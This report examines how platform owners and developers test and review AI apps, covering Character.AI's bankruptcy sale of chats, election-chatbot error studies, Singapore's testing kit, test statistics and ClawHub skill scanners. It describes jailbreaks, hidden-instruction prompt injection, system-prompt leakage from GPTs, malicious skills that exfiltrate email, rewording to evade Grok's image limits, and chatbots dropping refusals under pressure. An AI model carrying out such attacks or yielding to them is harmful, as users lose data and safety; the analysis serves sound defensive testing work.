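A bankrupt company may sell its users' data even if it promised to keep that data private. Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says it wanted to dispose of all or substantially all of its assets. These included the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), some users had discussed self-harm or eating disorders with "therapist" characters. The data also included IP addresses and Character.AI's risk scores for users it had flagged.

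Forty-two attorneys general objected to the proposed sale in November, noting that Character.AI's privacy policy had said "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have to follow that policy or honour deletion requests, and could resell the data. Character.AI argued that its policy already allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The judge encouraged the company to consider a privacy ombudsman, who would advise the court on the users' data, but did not require one.

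The proposed buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was one day old when Character.AI chose it as a lead bidder. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Character.AI later named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, as the buyer's backer. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract required a court order letting the chats move without anyone's further consent. Character.AI made several privacy assurances in the contract, but they expired when the sale closed, and the buyer made no privacy commitments for the period after that.

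On December 2, Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. It says that the new owner will run the service and that users' information must transfer so that they can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. Accounts of users under 18 will not transfer. The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8.

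The company's argument has some merit, because deleting everything would also harm users who value their chats. But it justifies transferring only the chats of people who want to continue. Character.AI could ask each user to accept the new owner and delete the accounts of those who refuse or never reply. It can probably separate accounts, since it plans to leave out under-18s, though it will miss children who gave a false age. A buyer would probably pay less for fewer accounts, so creditors would recover less. Creditors have a legitimate claim to the company's assets, but users shared intimate information on stated terms, and a buyer that wants the information should at least accept those terms.

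Such protections are hard to negotiate during a bankruptcy, when the company needs money quickly. An owner should commit earlier, by stating in its privacy policy that any buyer must follow the same policy and that users will get notice and time to delete their data before a sale.

The insurer's customers could be worse off than Character.AI's users if their platform owner failed. Someone who used the assistant on the insurer's website has no account with the owner and would probably never hear about the sale. The insurer can require the owner to delete its API logs before any transfer, but a bankruptcy court might not enforce that. An agreement that the owner will store nothing protects customers better, because it leaves no logs to sell.

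## Testing models and apps, and the standards for doing so

Permission checks and contracts lower the risk of a leak, but the insurer can find out whether they work only by testing its assistant. The platform owner will already have tested the base model and may have published good results. Those results are limited evidence about the assistant, because customers never use the base model alone.

### Why a good model can make a bad app

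Everything a developer adds to a model can change how it behaves. System instructions to keep answers short may lead it to leave out conditions. Retrieval adds text that strangers wrote and facts that nobody tested the model on. If the model has tools, a mistake can result in a wrong payment as well as a wrong sentence. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's media and telecoms regulator, also warns that fine-tuning can erode a model's safeguards.

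Small faults accumulate between the question and the reply. Suppose the insurer's server finds the right clause 95% of the time, the hosted model answers correctly from it 95% of the time, and the chatbot's rewording keeps every condition 97% of the time. If the faults are independent and any one of them spoils the answer, then

share of correct replies = 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 88%

A test of the hosted model alone would show 95% accuracy, but customers would get wrong answers at more than twice the rate measured in that test. A developer's additions can also make an app more reliable than its model, for example if the server blocks any draft answer that cites no clause.

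The insurer can run thousands of tests on its own server overnight. But unless the owner offers a test version that returns final replies in bulk, the insurer can see the chatbot's final wording only by typing in questions as a customer would. The insurer also has to repeat its tests whenever the owner changes a model, and the repeat tests are useful only if the insurer can run them before its customers get the new version.

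### Seven chatbots and the midterm elections

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search services. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the testers copied questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong, and in 5.9% the error could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

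The error rate depended more on the product than on the question. On voting questions, Anthropic's Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. Microsoft originally built Copilot on OpenAI's models, though it has since added others, so some of the gap between Copilot and ChatGPT may come from what each company added around the model. The products refused, failed or gave no answer on 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. An insurer that sells in several countries should therefore test its assistant in every language its customers use.

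McQue (2026) covered the results for NPR, the US public broadcaster, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic replied that the testers had done part of their research through its API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The testers answered that they had compared Claude's API and web responses and found them similar.

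The word "may" is unsatisfying because Anthropic is in a better position than anyone to know which safeguards run on which interface. Asking both interfaces the same questions on the same day, and publishing both sets of answers, would settle the matter. The error rate matters to developers even if Anthropic is right, because they build on the API, and it also matters to people who use Claude's website if the testers are right.

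Anthropic also told NPR that it had recently changed Claude's default instructions on Claude.ai, its consumer service, to improve answers to people who ask for voting advice. Apps built on the API don't inherit those instructions, because their developers write their own. An owner can fix a fault in its own chatbot this way and leave the fault in apps that use the same model, so it should at least tell developers what it changed.

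NPR ran a smaller test on five chatbots, posing as three New York voters with different politics. All five at first declined to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, in some of which the user said they were in a hurry, four produced lists of candidates for the liberal and conservative voters. If NPR had asked each question only once, it would have recorded five refusals.

OpenAI objected that NPR was trying to elicit a particular response and that most voters don't use ChatGPT this way. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives some support to the second point. In a one-week sample of 250,000 conversations, requests for whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of US conversations, or at most 25 requests. But the sample predates the busiest period. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that conversations about elections or voting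 rose from 0.51% of US conversations in that sample to more than 5% on Election Day, and that people were much more likely to ask for help choosing in obscure contests such as judicial races. OpenAI's objection is a good one if the aim is to estimate how often voters get such lists, but it has little force if the aim is to test whether a refusal holds when a user keeps pressing.

### Singapore's Starter Kit, step by step

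IMDA's kit is for developers who are about to release an app, and it has three steps. In the first, they decide which risks matter and set a pass mark for each before seeing any results, so they aren't tempted to change it later. The insurer would list what customers will use the assistant for, such as asking about cover or checking on a claim, and then decide which of the kit's five risks could do real harm in each use.

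IMDA does not set a universal pass mark, because some errors that are acceptable in a poetry app are unacceptable in a medical one. It recommends allowing no test failures for severe or illegal output. For other output, a developer can compare the app with human staff, similar apps, its previous version or the base model. The Singapore government's testing service, Litmus, has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe responses. A chatbot could therefore give 80 unsafe responses and still pass, although a single failure on a high-stakes question requires investigation.

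In the second step, developers test the whole app from the outside and then its parts.

| Risk | Test of the whole app | What to measure | Example for the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Questions with known answers, and questions outside the app's subject | Accuracy and completeness of answers; whether it declines off-topic questions | "Does my policy cover a missed connection?" |
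| Bias in decision making | Compare groups; change one personal detail and ask again | Differences in the outcome | The same claim from customers aged 30 and 80 |
| Undesirable content | Requests for harmful or forbidden material | How often and how easily it appears; wrongful refusals | A request for a forged medical certificate |
| Data leakage | Attempts to extract each type of sensitive data | How often and how easily each type leaks; wrongful refusals | One customer asks about another's claim |
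| Adversarial prompts | Attacks by the user, and instructions hidden in material the app reads | Share of attacks resisted | A hotel's email with a hidden instruction |

For hallucination, IMDA recommends breaking a long answer into separate claims and comparing them with those in a model answer.

precision = accurate claims in the answer ÷ all claims in the answer

completeness = accurate claims in the answer ÷ claims in the model answer

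Suppose the insurer's model answer makes five claims: the policy pays after a four-hour delay, it pays up to €500, it requires receipts, the flights must be on one booking, and the customer must claim within 30 days. The assistant gets the first three right, adds that it doesn't matter how the customer booked, and omits the deadline. Three of its four claims are true, so its precision is 75%. It covers three of the model answer's five claims, so its completeness is 60%. The insurer should also look at which claims failed, because the one false claim could cost this customer her whole payment.

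IMDA suggests that a question-answering app might put precision ahead of completeness, since users can ask a follow-up question. That is poor advice for insurance, because a customer who doesn't know about the 30-day limit has no reason to ask about it.

If there is no reference answer, the developer can instead check grounding, or whether the source documents support each claim. Oumi did this with Google's AI Overviews. IMDA also recommends testing the retrieval step separately, because an app can give the right answer after fetching the wrong document. If the insurer's server fetched last year's policy and the clause had not changed, testing only the answer would miss the fault.

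The kit offers no ready-made benchmark for data leakage, because what can leak depends on what the app can reach. The insurer could create fictional customers with invented claims and bank details, log in as one of them and try many ways of getting another customer's file. A simple program can search the answers for the exact account numbers, but it would miss an illness described in different words, so a person or a second model has to read the answers too. The insurer also has to count wrongful refusals, because otherwise an assistant that refused to tell customers about their own claims would get a perfect score.

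The kit's "direct" attacks correspond roughly to jailbreaks and its "indirect" ones to prompt injection. Developers can borrow techniques from public collections, such as Meta's CyberSecEval 4 and, for hidden instructions, Microsoft's BIPIA, but IMDA cautions that they may need adapting to the app. Because a fixed list of attacks doesn't change with the app's replies, IMDA also recommends red teaming, in which people or an attacking model adjust each attempt to the last reply. One possible measure is the number of turns before an attack succeeds. Developers can check whether a filter helps by running the same attacks with it on and off.

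Developers can use a second model to grade the answers, but IMDA warns that the grading model may share the faults it is meant to find, or give longer answers higher grades. Human experts should check a sample of its grades.

The third step is to compare the results with the pass marks, fix what failed and test again. The new test should include fresh questions, because a developer who adjusts an app until it passes the same questions may have corrected only its answers to those.

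### The pilot behind the kit

The kit draws on a pilot that IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched in February 2025. The pilot matched 17 organisations deploying generative AI apps with 16 specialist testing firms. All the apps were live or about to be, and the testers had to be independent of the organisations that built or deployed the apps. Twelve of the 17 apps were for internal users, and 12 had a person check the output as part of the normal workflow.

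Only five of the 17 tests used off-the-shelf benchmarks. Ten used simulated situations, nine used data specific to the app and seven used red teaming. The benchmarks worked for risks that are similar across apps, such as offensive content. They couldn't be used to check whether an app had answered correctly from its owner's internal documents, because no public benchmark contains those documents or the right answers.

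Few organisations had suitable test data either, so the testers often had to create it. One firm had a language model write questions from the document behind a road-safety chatbot. Another took 100 ordinary queries to an anti-money-laundering assistant, removed some values and made some numbers wrong. One firm tested Changi Airport's chatbot for travellers by using another model to attack it and looking for harmful replies in six categories. Another simulated many realistic conversations with the chatbot and also checked whether it refused questions it should have answered. The insurer could copy most of these methods.

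The pilot is good evidence of how companies test apps but not of how well the tests work, because IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the results. The organisations chose which risks to test, and they chose inaccuracy for 15 apps but security and inappropriate disclosure of data for only three each. That is understandable when most users are employees, but an assistant that serves the public from claim files needs different priorities.

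### How many clean tests are enough

An app that passes every test may still have a true failure rate above zero. Suppose it fails on a proportion *p* of questions. The chance that it answers *n* independent questions without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate reasonably consistent with passing all *n* is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%.

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

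| Tests without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wide one. That is enough to expose an app that is wrong one time in three, as Claude was on voting questions, but not to show that a serious fault is rare. An app that passes all 200 might still fail once in every 70 questions. IMDA also says in its kit that roughly 10,000 prompts would detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. That would take about 92,000 prompts. With 10,000, the chance of seeing even one failure is about 63%.

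One failure in 3,000 tests is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.16%. If the model that grades the answers misses a fifth of the failures, 3,000 tests with no detected failures are consistent with a true rate of up to 0.125%. Even at a true rate of 0.1%, an assistant that answers 200,000 questions a year would fail 200 times.

The rule also assumes the tests are a random sample of what customers will ask. Three thousand rewordings of ten questions aren't 3,000 independent tests, and a sample taken in spring doesn't cover the questions customers will ask if a volcano later closes the airports.

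The assumption fails completely for attackers, because they keep adjusting their phrasing until it works rather than choosing phrasings at random. Suppose that one phrasing in a million gets the assistant to reveal another customer's file. A random test of 3,000 phrasings would miss it 99.7% of the time, and the insurer could truthfully report a failure rate below 0.1%. But an attacker who finds that phrasing can reuse it and sell it to others, and it will work nearly every time. A more useful measure for attacks is how much time or money a skilled team spent before it succeeded, which UK AISI and FAR.AI report.

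### Standards for management and standards for behaviour

Platform owners cite several standards. Some describe how a company should manage its AI, and others measure what a model does.

NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (AI 600-1), published in final form in July 2024, is a guide to managing 12 risks, including hallucination (which NIST calls "confabulation"), data privacy and information security. It suggests more than 200 actions, such as checking the sources that a system cites, both before and after release, and not drawing broad conclusions from narrow or anecdotal tests. Both suggestions are sensible, and the second applies to anyone who judges an app by its base model's scores. But the profile is voluntary and sets no pass marks, and NIST doesn't certify anyone. Developers therefore learn very little from an owner's claim to follow it unless the owner also publishes what it did and what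 it found.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, also covers how a company manages AI, but outside auditors can certify a company against it. The company must have a policy on AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists controls, including some on testing, and the company may leave out a control with a justification. The company also sets its own test criteria, so an insurer that decided 80% accuracy was good enough, recorded its reasons and followed its procedures could in principle conform.

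A certificate therefore shows that a company has a working process, which is useful because companies without one tend to lose track of faults. It doesn't show that any particular safeguard is on, and an auditor who samples a company's procedures could easily miss one wrong setting. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, more than a year before it disclosed the eleven-month gap in its bioweapons filters.

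MLCommons, an industry consortium, tests models' behaviour with its AILuminate safety benchmark, which uses 12,000 prompts in 12 categories of harm, from violent crime to unqualified specialist advice. It keeps these prompts secret so that developers can't train their models on them, and publishes a separate set for practice. Other models judge the answers. The top grade requires fewer than 0.1% of answers to break the rules. If the prompts are spread evenly, each category has about 1,000, so by the 3/*n* rule a perfect score in one category shows only that the model's rate of rule-breaking answers there is likely to be below about 0.3%.

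MLCommons is also developing a jailbreak benchmark. It tests a model on harmful requests with and without known attack techniques and measures how far the safety score falls. This drop is more informative than the score under attack alone because it distinguishes a model that is easy to jailbreak from one that answers harmful requests even without an attack. In January 2026, IMDA listed the full version as in development.

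| Standard | What it examines | Who checks | What a good result proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST profile | Management steps | Nobody, unless the company arranges it | Very little alone |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management process | Outside auditor | The company follows its own documented process |
| AILuminate safety | Answers to hidden prompts | MLCommons | Harmful answers are rare on requests like those tested |
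| AILuminate jailbreak | The same requests with and without attacks | MLCommons | The model resists the attacks in the set |

The insurer can't use any of the four to check whether its assistant explains missed connections correctly. An owner could satisfy all of them and still have a model that leaves out "unless you booked separately". The insurer can use them to rule out careless owners or weakly protected models, but it still has to write its own test questions.

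### Who tests the owners

Most published figures on a leading model come from the company that sells it. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside assessors more access than before. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describe the arrangements.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
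| What they see | Much of what an employee sees | What falls within the scope agreed with each |
| Who decides on publication | METR; Anthropic has no veto | The assessors, though OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories of information | Confidential information |

Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish than METR. OpenAI gives access to more organisations, so they are less likely to all overlook the same problem. But an assessor working to an agreed scope can miss a fault that nobody thought to include. A company could also withhold an embarrassing result by calling it confidential. This would be harder if every report marked where the company had removed something and the assessor could state whether the removal affected its conclusions. Delays also matter to developers, since an insurer may choose a model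 in its first weeks on sale and build on it for years.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison accurately describes their access but not their authority, because a bank can't remove its examiners, whereas METR is at Anthropic by agreement. An assessor that hopes for continued access has a reason to be tactful, which publication rights only partly offset.

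The election testers didn't need permission and could publish whatever they found. But they couldn't see which safeguards were running, so Anthropic could question their results without showing they were wrong. An embedded assessor could have checked which safeguards were running. Owners could help outside testers, and every developer on the API, by publishing a list of the safeguards that run on each interface and updating it whenever one changes.

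## Reviewing third-party apps before and after listing

Outside assessors can spend months on a few leading models, but a directory may list tens of thousands of apps. Its owner has to decide which to admit and notice when an admitted app changes. OpenAI once let developers publish without review but now checks submissions first. ClawHub, a registry of skills for AI agents, lets anyone with a GitHub account publish and relies mainly on automated scanners.

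### OpenAI's early stores

OpenAI opened its first store for ChatGPT plugins in March 2023 and stopped accepting new ones that November. *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem* (Yan, Wan et al., 2024) examined all 1,038 plugins in the store and found 173 with broken access control, which can let one user reach another's data, and 368 that could leak their developers' credentials. OpenAI required plugins to link to legal documents about their use of data, but 271 had links that didn't work. A simple program can find dead links, so OpenAI either wasn't checking them or wasn't acting on the results.

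The GPT Store followed in January 2024, listing custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, with their own instructions, files and connections. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A First Look at GPT Apps*, report that developers could publish a GPT without review. Of the 10,000 most popular GPTs, 7,706 were still public when the researchers tested them, and 6,920 of those (90%) disclosed their system instructions. An insurer that had written its fraud checks into a GPT's instructions could therefore have exposed them to anyone using it.

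In March 2024 the GPT Store gave users little help in choosing a GPT. It showed no ratings or reviews from other users, and some descriptions exaggerated or misstated what a GPT did, according to *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2024).

A year later, *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) tested a random sample of 14,904 GPTs against seven kinds of attack. More than 95% lacked adequate protection. Role-play jailbreaks worked on 96.51%, and 91.22% produced phishing material. Nearly a third failed all seven tests. OpenAI's base models were generally more secure but also failed some of the tests, so the GPTs had inherited part of their weakness. Reviewing apps one by one could not have solved this, because rejecting every weak GPT would have removed almost all GPTs from the store.

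*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found that only 2,051 of 755,297 GPTs, or 0.27%, broke OpenAI's rules outright. A review that looks only for bad developers would therefore have passed almost all the weak apps.

### What the current plugin rules cover

Most of OpenAI's current rules for plugins with their own servers concern tools, which are functions on the developer's server that ChatGPT's model can call. The insurer might offer one tool to look up a claim and another to cancel a policy.

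| Rule | Risk it addresses | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Developers verify their identity and give a support contact | None directly, but it deters fraud | The quality of the app |
| Results must be accurate | Hallucination | Finding and correcting errors |
| Tool descriptions must match what the tools do | Leakage through hidden functions | Keeping the descriptions true after an update |
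| Plugins collect only the data they need, and no card data, government identifiers or passwords | Leakage | Keeping each customer's records separate |
| Plugins may not tell the model to override safeguards or seek secrets | Jailbreaks and leakage caused by the developer | Resisting attacks by users |
| Developers label tools that can destroy or change something | Harm from a mistaken answer or a prompt injection | Login checks and confirmation by a person |
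| OpenAI scans skills automatically | Jailbreaks and leakage | Whatever the scanner misses |
| OpenAI can remove a plugin that breaks the rules | Any of the four, once someone notices | Watching for faults |

No rule covers the accuracy or age of training data. The closest rule is a ban on scraping websites without authorisation, which concerns whether a developer obtained its data lawfully. The insurer still has to check its own fine-tuning examples.

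The rules for labelling tools are more precise than the others. A developer must state whether each tool only reads information, whether it can do something destructive or irreversible, and whether it reaches public or open-ended destinations. A tool that looks up an insurance claim only reads information, while one that adds a receipt changes the file without destroying anything. A tool that cancels a policy is destructive even if the customer could reinstate the policy, because OpenAI does not accept that an action is harmless just because it can be undone.

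ChatGPT's safeguards use these labels, so a developer who marks a cancellation as read-only could weaken a check that protects the customer. OpenAI can challenge a label through its automated review, and the developer can appeal. OpenAI also bans catch-all tools that hide several operations behind one name, because reviewers can't assess hidden operations.

The developer of a plugin that requires a login must provide a demo account with sample data. With one account, OpenAI can test whether the insurer's tools work, but not whether one customer can open another's file. It could ask for two accounts and try to open each one's files from the other.

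When users connect an app, ChatGPT shows them what types of data it may share with the developer. They can disconnect the app at any time, which stops further access but doesn't retrieve data the developer already has. The guidelines allow OpenAI to remove a listed plugin but set no timetable for retesting one. Without retesting, a good review in March is weak evidence of how the assistant behaves in September, because the insurer can change its server without uploading a new version.

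### ClawHub's scanners

OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, became popular in early 2026, and its users share skills for it on the ClawHub registry. Xiong and Zhang (2026) found in *After the Party* that the registry grew from 33,399 to 65,175 listings in 91 days, a net gain of about 350 a day. User feedback didn't keep up with this growth. By June, 77.86% of listings had no stars or comments, and only 1.72% had any comments.

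Of the skills the researchers could read, 85.06% contained text suggesting powerful actions, such as running commands or connecting to the internet. These actions aren't a sign of bad intent, since a skill that books flights has to use the internet, but they let a bad skill on ClawHub do much more than give a wrong answer.

ClawHub displays verdicts from three scanners. One uses a language model to read the skill. Another uses static analysis, which looks for risky patterns without running anything. The third, VirusTotal, combines the results of many security companies' scanners. All three gave a clear verdict on 61,990 listings and disagreed on 23,702 of them (38%). At least one scanner flagged 24,148 listings, but all three flagged only 446.

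To find out which scanner was right, two people with experience in software security judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. They marked a skill if it raised a concern that deserved human review, which is a much lower standard than being malicious.

| Scanner | Sensitivity (share of concerns caught) | False-positive rate | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 18.72% | 67.40% |
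| Static analysis | 21.67% | 4.62% | 74.84% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 15.46% | 50.74% |

These rates apply only to a small pool of skills in the registry. The researchers needed skills whose current files exactly matched an archive from March, and only 276 qualified. They drew the 180 from that pool and weighted the results to represent it. The pool excludes every skill published or updated after March, including much of the spring boom, and the scanners may do better or worse on those.

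Even used together, the three scanners missed about a third of the skills that deserved review. The rates in the table imply that about 107 of the 276 skills deserved it. All three scanners passed 154 skills, and the human judges would have marked 24.16% of those, or about 37.

share of concerns caught by at least one scanner = (107 − 37) ÷ 107 ≈ 65%

That is only four percentage points more than the language model caught alone. Requiring the scanners to agree would be worse, because they rarely do. Xiong and Zhang recommend that a registry show which version each check examined, when, and whether a person or a program did it, instead of combining the results into one badge. ClawHub became less transparent during the study. The public archive of its skill files became inaccessible, and its pages stopped showing comments.

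### Why "vulnerable", "flagged" and "malicious" give different rates

Liu and colleagues tested suspicious skills by running them. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two other registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. An automated search for risky code and instructions flagged 4,287. The researchers ran each of these for up to 60 seconds in an isolated environment baited with fake access keys, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers then reviewed those by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection.

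One of the 157 was a calculator that secretly gave an attacker control of the user's machine, and another was an email skill that secretly copied every message to an attacker. A single attacker was behind more than half of the 157. The registries removed all of them after the researchers reported them. This suggests that registries will act on solid evidence, but it doesn't suggest that they would have found that evidence themselves.

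The true number is higher. The researchers rechecked 413 of the 4,130 candidate skills they hadn't confirmed, and 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to work. If the rest were similar, the tests missed about 80 such attacks. Another 93.2% of the rechecked skills contained triggers that had not fired within 60 seconds. The researchers also never ran the 94,093 skills that the automated search had passed.

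Even so, few flags led to a confirmed attack. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that ClawHub's scanners flagged 46.8% of its skills, compared with 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. One reason for high rates is that scanners usually check a skill without looking at the project it belongs to. For example, a skill that searches for stored passwords looks alarming on its own, but it may be part of a well-documented project for auditing passwords.

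Holzbauer and colleagues therefore had a language model compare flagged skills with the documentation and code in their GitHub repositories. Of 2,887 cases that two scanners had flagged, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. The test left out ClawHub, whose skills have no such repository, so it doesn't show that ClawHub's flags are nearly all wrong. It also depends on the repository being accurate, and an attacker can write documentation that makes a malicious skill look safe.

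The evidence that the other flags were false alarms is weak. Two people checked 18 of the repositories by hand and judged them all benign, but that result is consistent with as many as about 15% of the repositories being bad.

| What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| Vulnerable: GPTs without adequate protection (Ogundoyin and colleagues) | Over 95% of 14,904 |
| Flagged: skills that ClawHub's scanners marked (Holzbauer and colleagues) | 46.8% |
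| Worth a human review (Xiong and Zhang) | About 39% of 276 |
| Still suspicious in context, among flagged skills (Holzbauer and colleagues) | 0.52% of 2,887 |
| Malicious: skills confirmed to do deliberate harm (Liu and colleagues) | 0.16% of 98,380 |

The insurer's assistant could be vulnerable without being malicious if a clever question gets it to reveal another customer's file. A scanner might also flag it just because it handles bank details. The insurer should fix a vulnerability, someone should look into a flag, and the platform owner should remove a malicious app at once.

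Even researchers use these terms inconsistently. Liu and colleagues say an earlier study found "potentially risky patterns" in 26.1% of skills, but Holzbauer and colleagues describe what appears to be the same result as the share with a security vulnerability. If a platform owner removed a quarter of its listings on that basis, it would mostly punish honest developers. Quoting only the 0.16% would make its registry sound safer than it is.

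### Grok and the phone app stores

Chatbots are also apps in other companies' stores. Apple and Google review ChatGPT and Grok before phone users can download them, which gives the two companies some power over a platform owner that neglects its own safeguards.

In January 2026, people used Grok, which is built into the social network X, to make sexualised images of real women and of children. Reuters' *Democratic US senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off* (2026) reports that three Democratic senators called on Apple and Google to remove both X and Grok until X dealt with the violations. The senators pointed out that both companies defend their control of app distribution, in public and in court, by saying that their stores are safer than direct downloads. In a letter quoted in *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, they argued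 that failing to act would undermine that claim.

Apple did act, but privately. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describes a letter that Apple sent the senators on January 30. Apple had found that X and Grok both broke its rules and had demanded a plan for moderating content. It rejected xAI's first update as inadequate. After a second round of updates, it was satisfied with X but threatened to remove Grok. It later approved another version of Grok. The public learned of the threat only in April.

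The threat seems to have helped. During the dispute, xAI limited image editing to paying subscribers and restricted the editing of pictures of real people. But NBC News found that users could get around some of the limits by rewording their requests. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the service. Sherman (2026), a campaigner, wrote in the opinion piece *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* that both stores still offered Grok in December.

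Apple approves a version of an app, but Grok's images come from a model on xAI's servers, and xAI can change that model without submitting a new version. Apple can test the app again and threaten to remove it, but Apple can't fix the model or see most of what users make with it.

Apple has been stricter with other chatbots. *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store* (Sorace, 2026) describes how Apple removed Talkie AI, which had 11 million monthly users, in November after reports that the app's characters had sent sexual messages to children. The two cases may differ in ways that justify a warning for one and removal for the other. But if a store doesn't explain such decisions, developers may reasonably suspect that it gives powerful owners more chances.

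App stores can miss many smaller "nudify" apps, which undress people in photographs. In July, San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 of these apps, and Apple removed several (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). In October, Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) reported that test accounts for a 13-year-old boy could reach 135 such apps. Both stores base age ratings on what developers say about their own apps, so parental controls made little difference.

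The 135 apps had earned $3.9 billion in total. Sherman gives this figure as Apple's and Google's revenue, but a store normally takes only a share of what an app earns. The total probably includes money from ordinary uses, since the searches covered general photo editors and video generators.

Apple said it removes developers who add forbidden features after review, which it calls "bait-and-switch". It also tightened its rules on hidden features. In November it removed 19 apps that had concealed abusive tools behind ordinary ones, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026). Developers who hide features are hard to catch before listing, but Apple and Google could repeat the Tech Transparency Project's simple test every week. The project typed 14 search terms, downloaded the first 15 results for each and tried them on pictures of invented women.

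Removal also comes too late for people who have already installed the app. Apps that the two companies had taken down still worked on the test phones that already had them. If an app's feature depends on a hosted model, the model's owner can disable it on every phone at once by closing the developer's account. Stores and model owners therefore need a way to tell each other about such apps.

### The price of strict review

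To have a person spend half an hour on each new listing, ClawHub would need about 22 full-time reviewers every day of the week.

350 listings × 0.5 hours = 175 hours a day

175 ÷ 8 ≈ 22 reviewers

This cost doesn't include updates. A company like OpenAI could easily afford it, but a community registry might not be able to. Automated checks are much cheaper. Holzbauer and colleagues spent about one cent comparing each skill with its repository, so checking 65,000 skills that way would cost about $650.

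A registry with few reviewers can start with its most popular skills. On ClawHub, the top 1% of skills, about 650, received 21.36% of downloads, and the top 10% received 46.93%. Reviewing the top 1% would take about 325 hours. But a new malicious skill can harm its first users before it becomes popular, and attackers can inflate download counts, so the registry should also prioritize new skills that can run commands or read passwords.

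Strict review also delays fixes. An insurer whose assistant is quoting last year's policy shouldn't have to wait for approval to correct it. The platform owner could reasonably review changes to what a tool can do, such as a new ability to cancel policies, but not changes to the text it returns. Because a dishonest developer could abuse that freedom, the owner also needs to test listed apps at random, from accounts the developer can't recognise as the reviewer's. OpenAI warns that it may take longer to approve plugins that embed web pages, or may reject them if it can't assess the content. That seems fair, since the developer can change an embedded page at any time.

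Review gives a platform owner power over its competitors, and this is the hardest drawback to measure. OpenAI says plugins should offer something that its own products don't. This rule keeps out pointless copies, but it could also count against the insurer's assistant if OpenAI later added its own tool for comparing travel cover.

Apple faced such a conflict in the Grok dispute. While deciding whether to remove Grok, it was also defending a lawsuit that accused it of suppressing apps like Grok (Bonk, 2026, *Elon Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI just moved to dismiss their lawsuit*). Removing Grok might have protected the people in the images, but it might also have looked like an attack on a rival. The plaintiffs dropped their claims against Apple in September but kept those against OpenAI, and neither side disclosed any terms (Constantin, 2026, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*).

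Governments can use the same power. The senators said Apple and Google had been patient with Grok but had quickly removed apps for reporting immigration enforcement after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security. Apple maintains that it removed one of those apps, ICEBlock, for safety reasons, according to AppleInsider's *Safety concerns forced ICEblock removal, Apple tells lawmaker* (2026).

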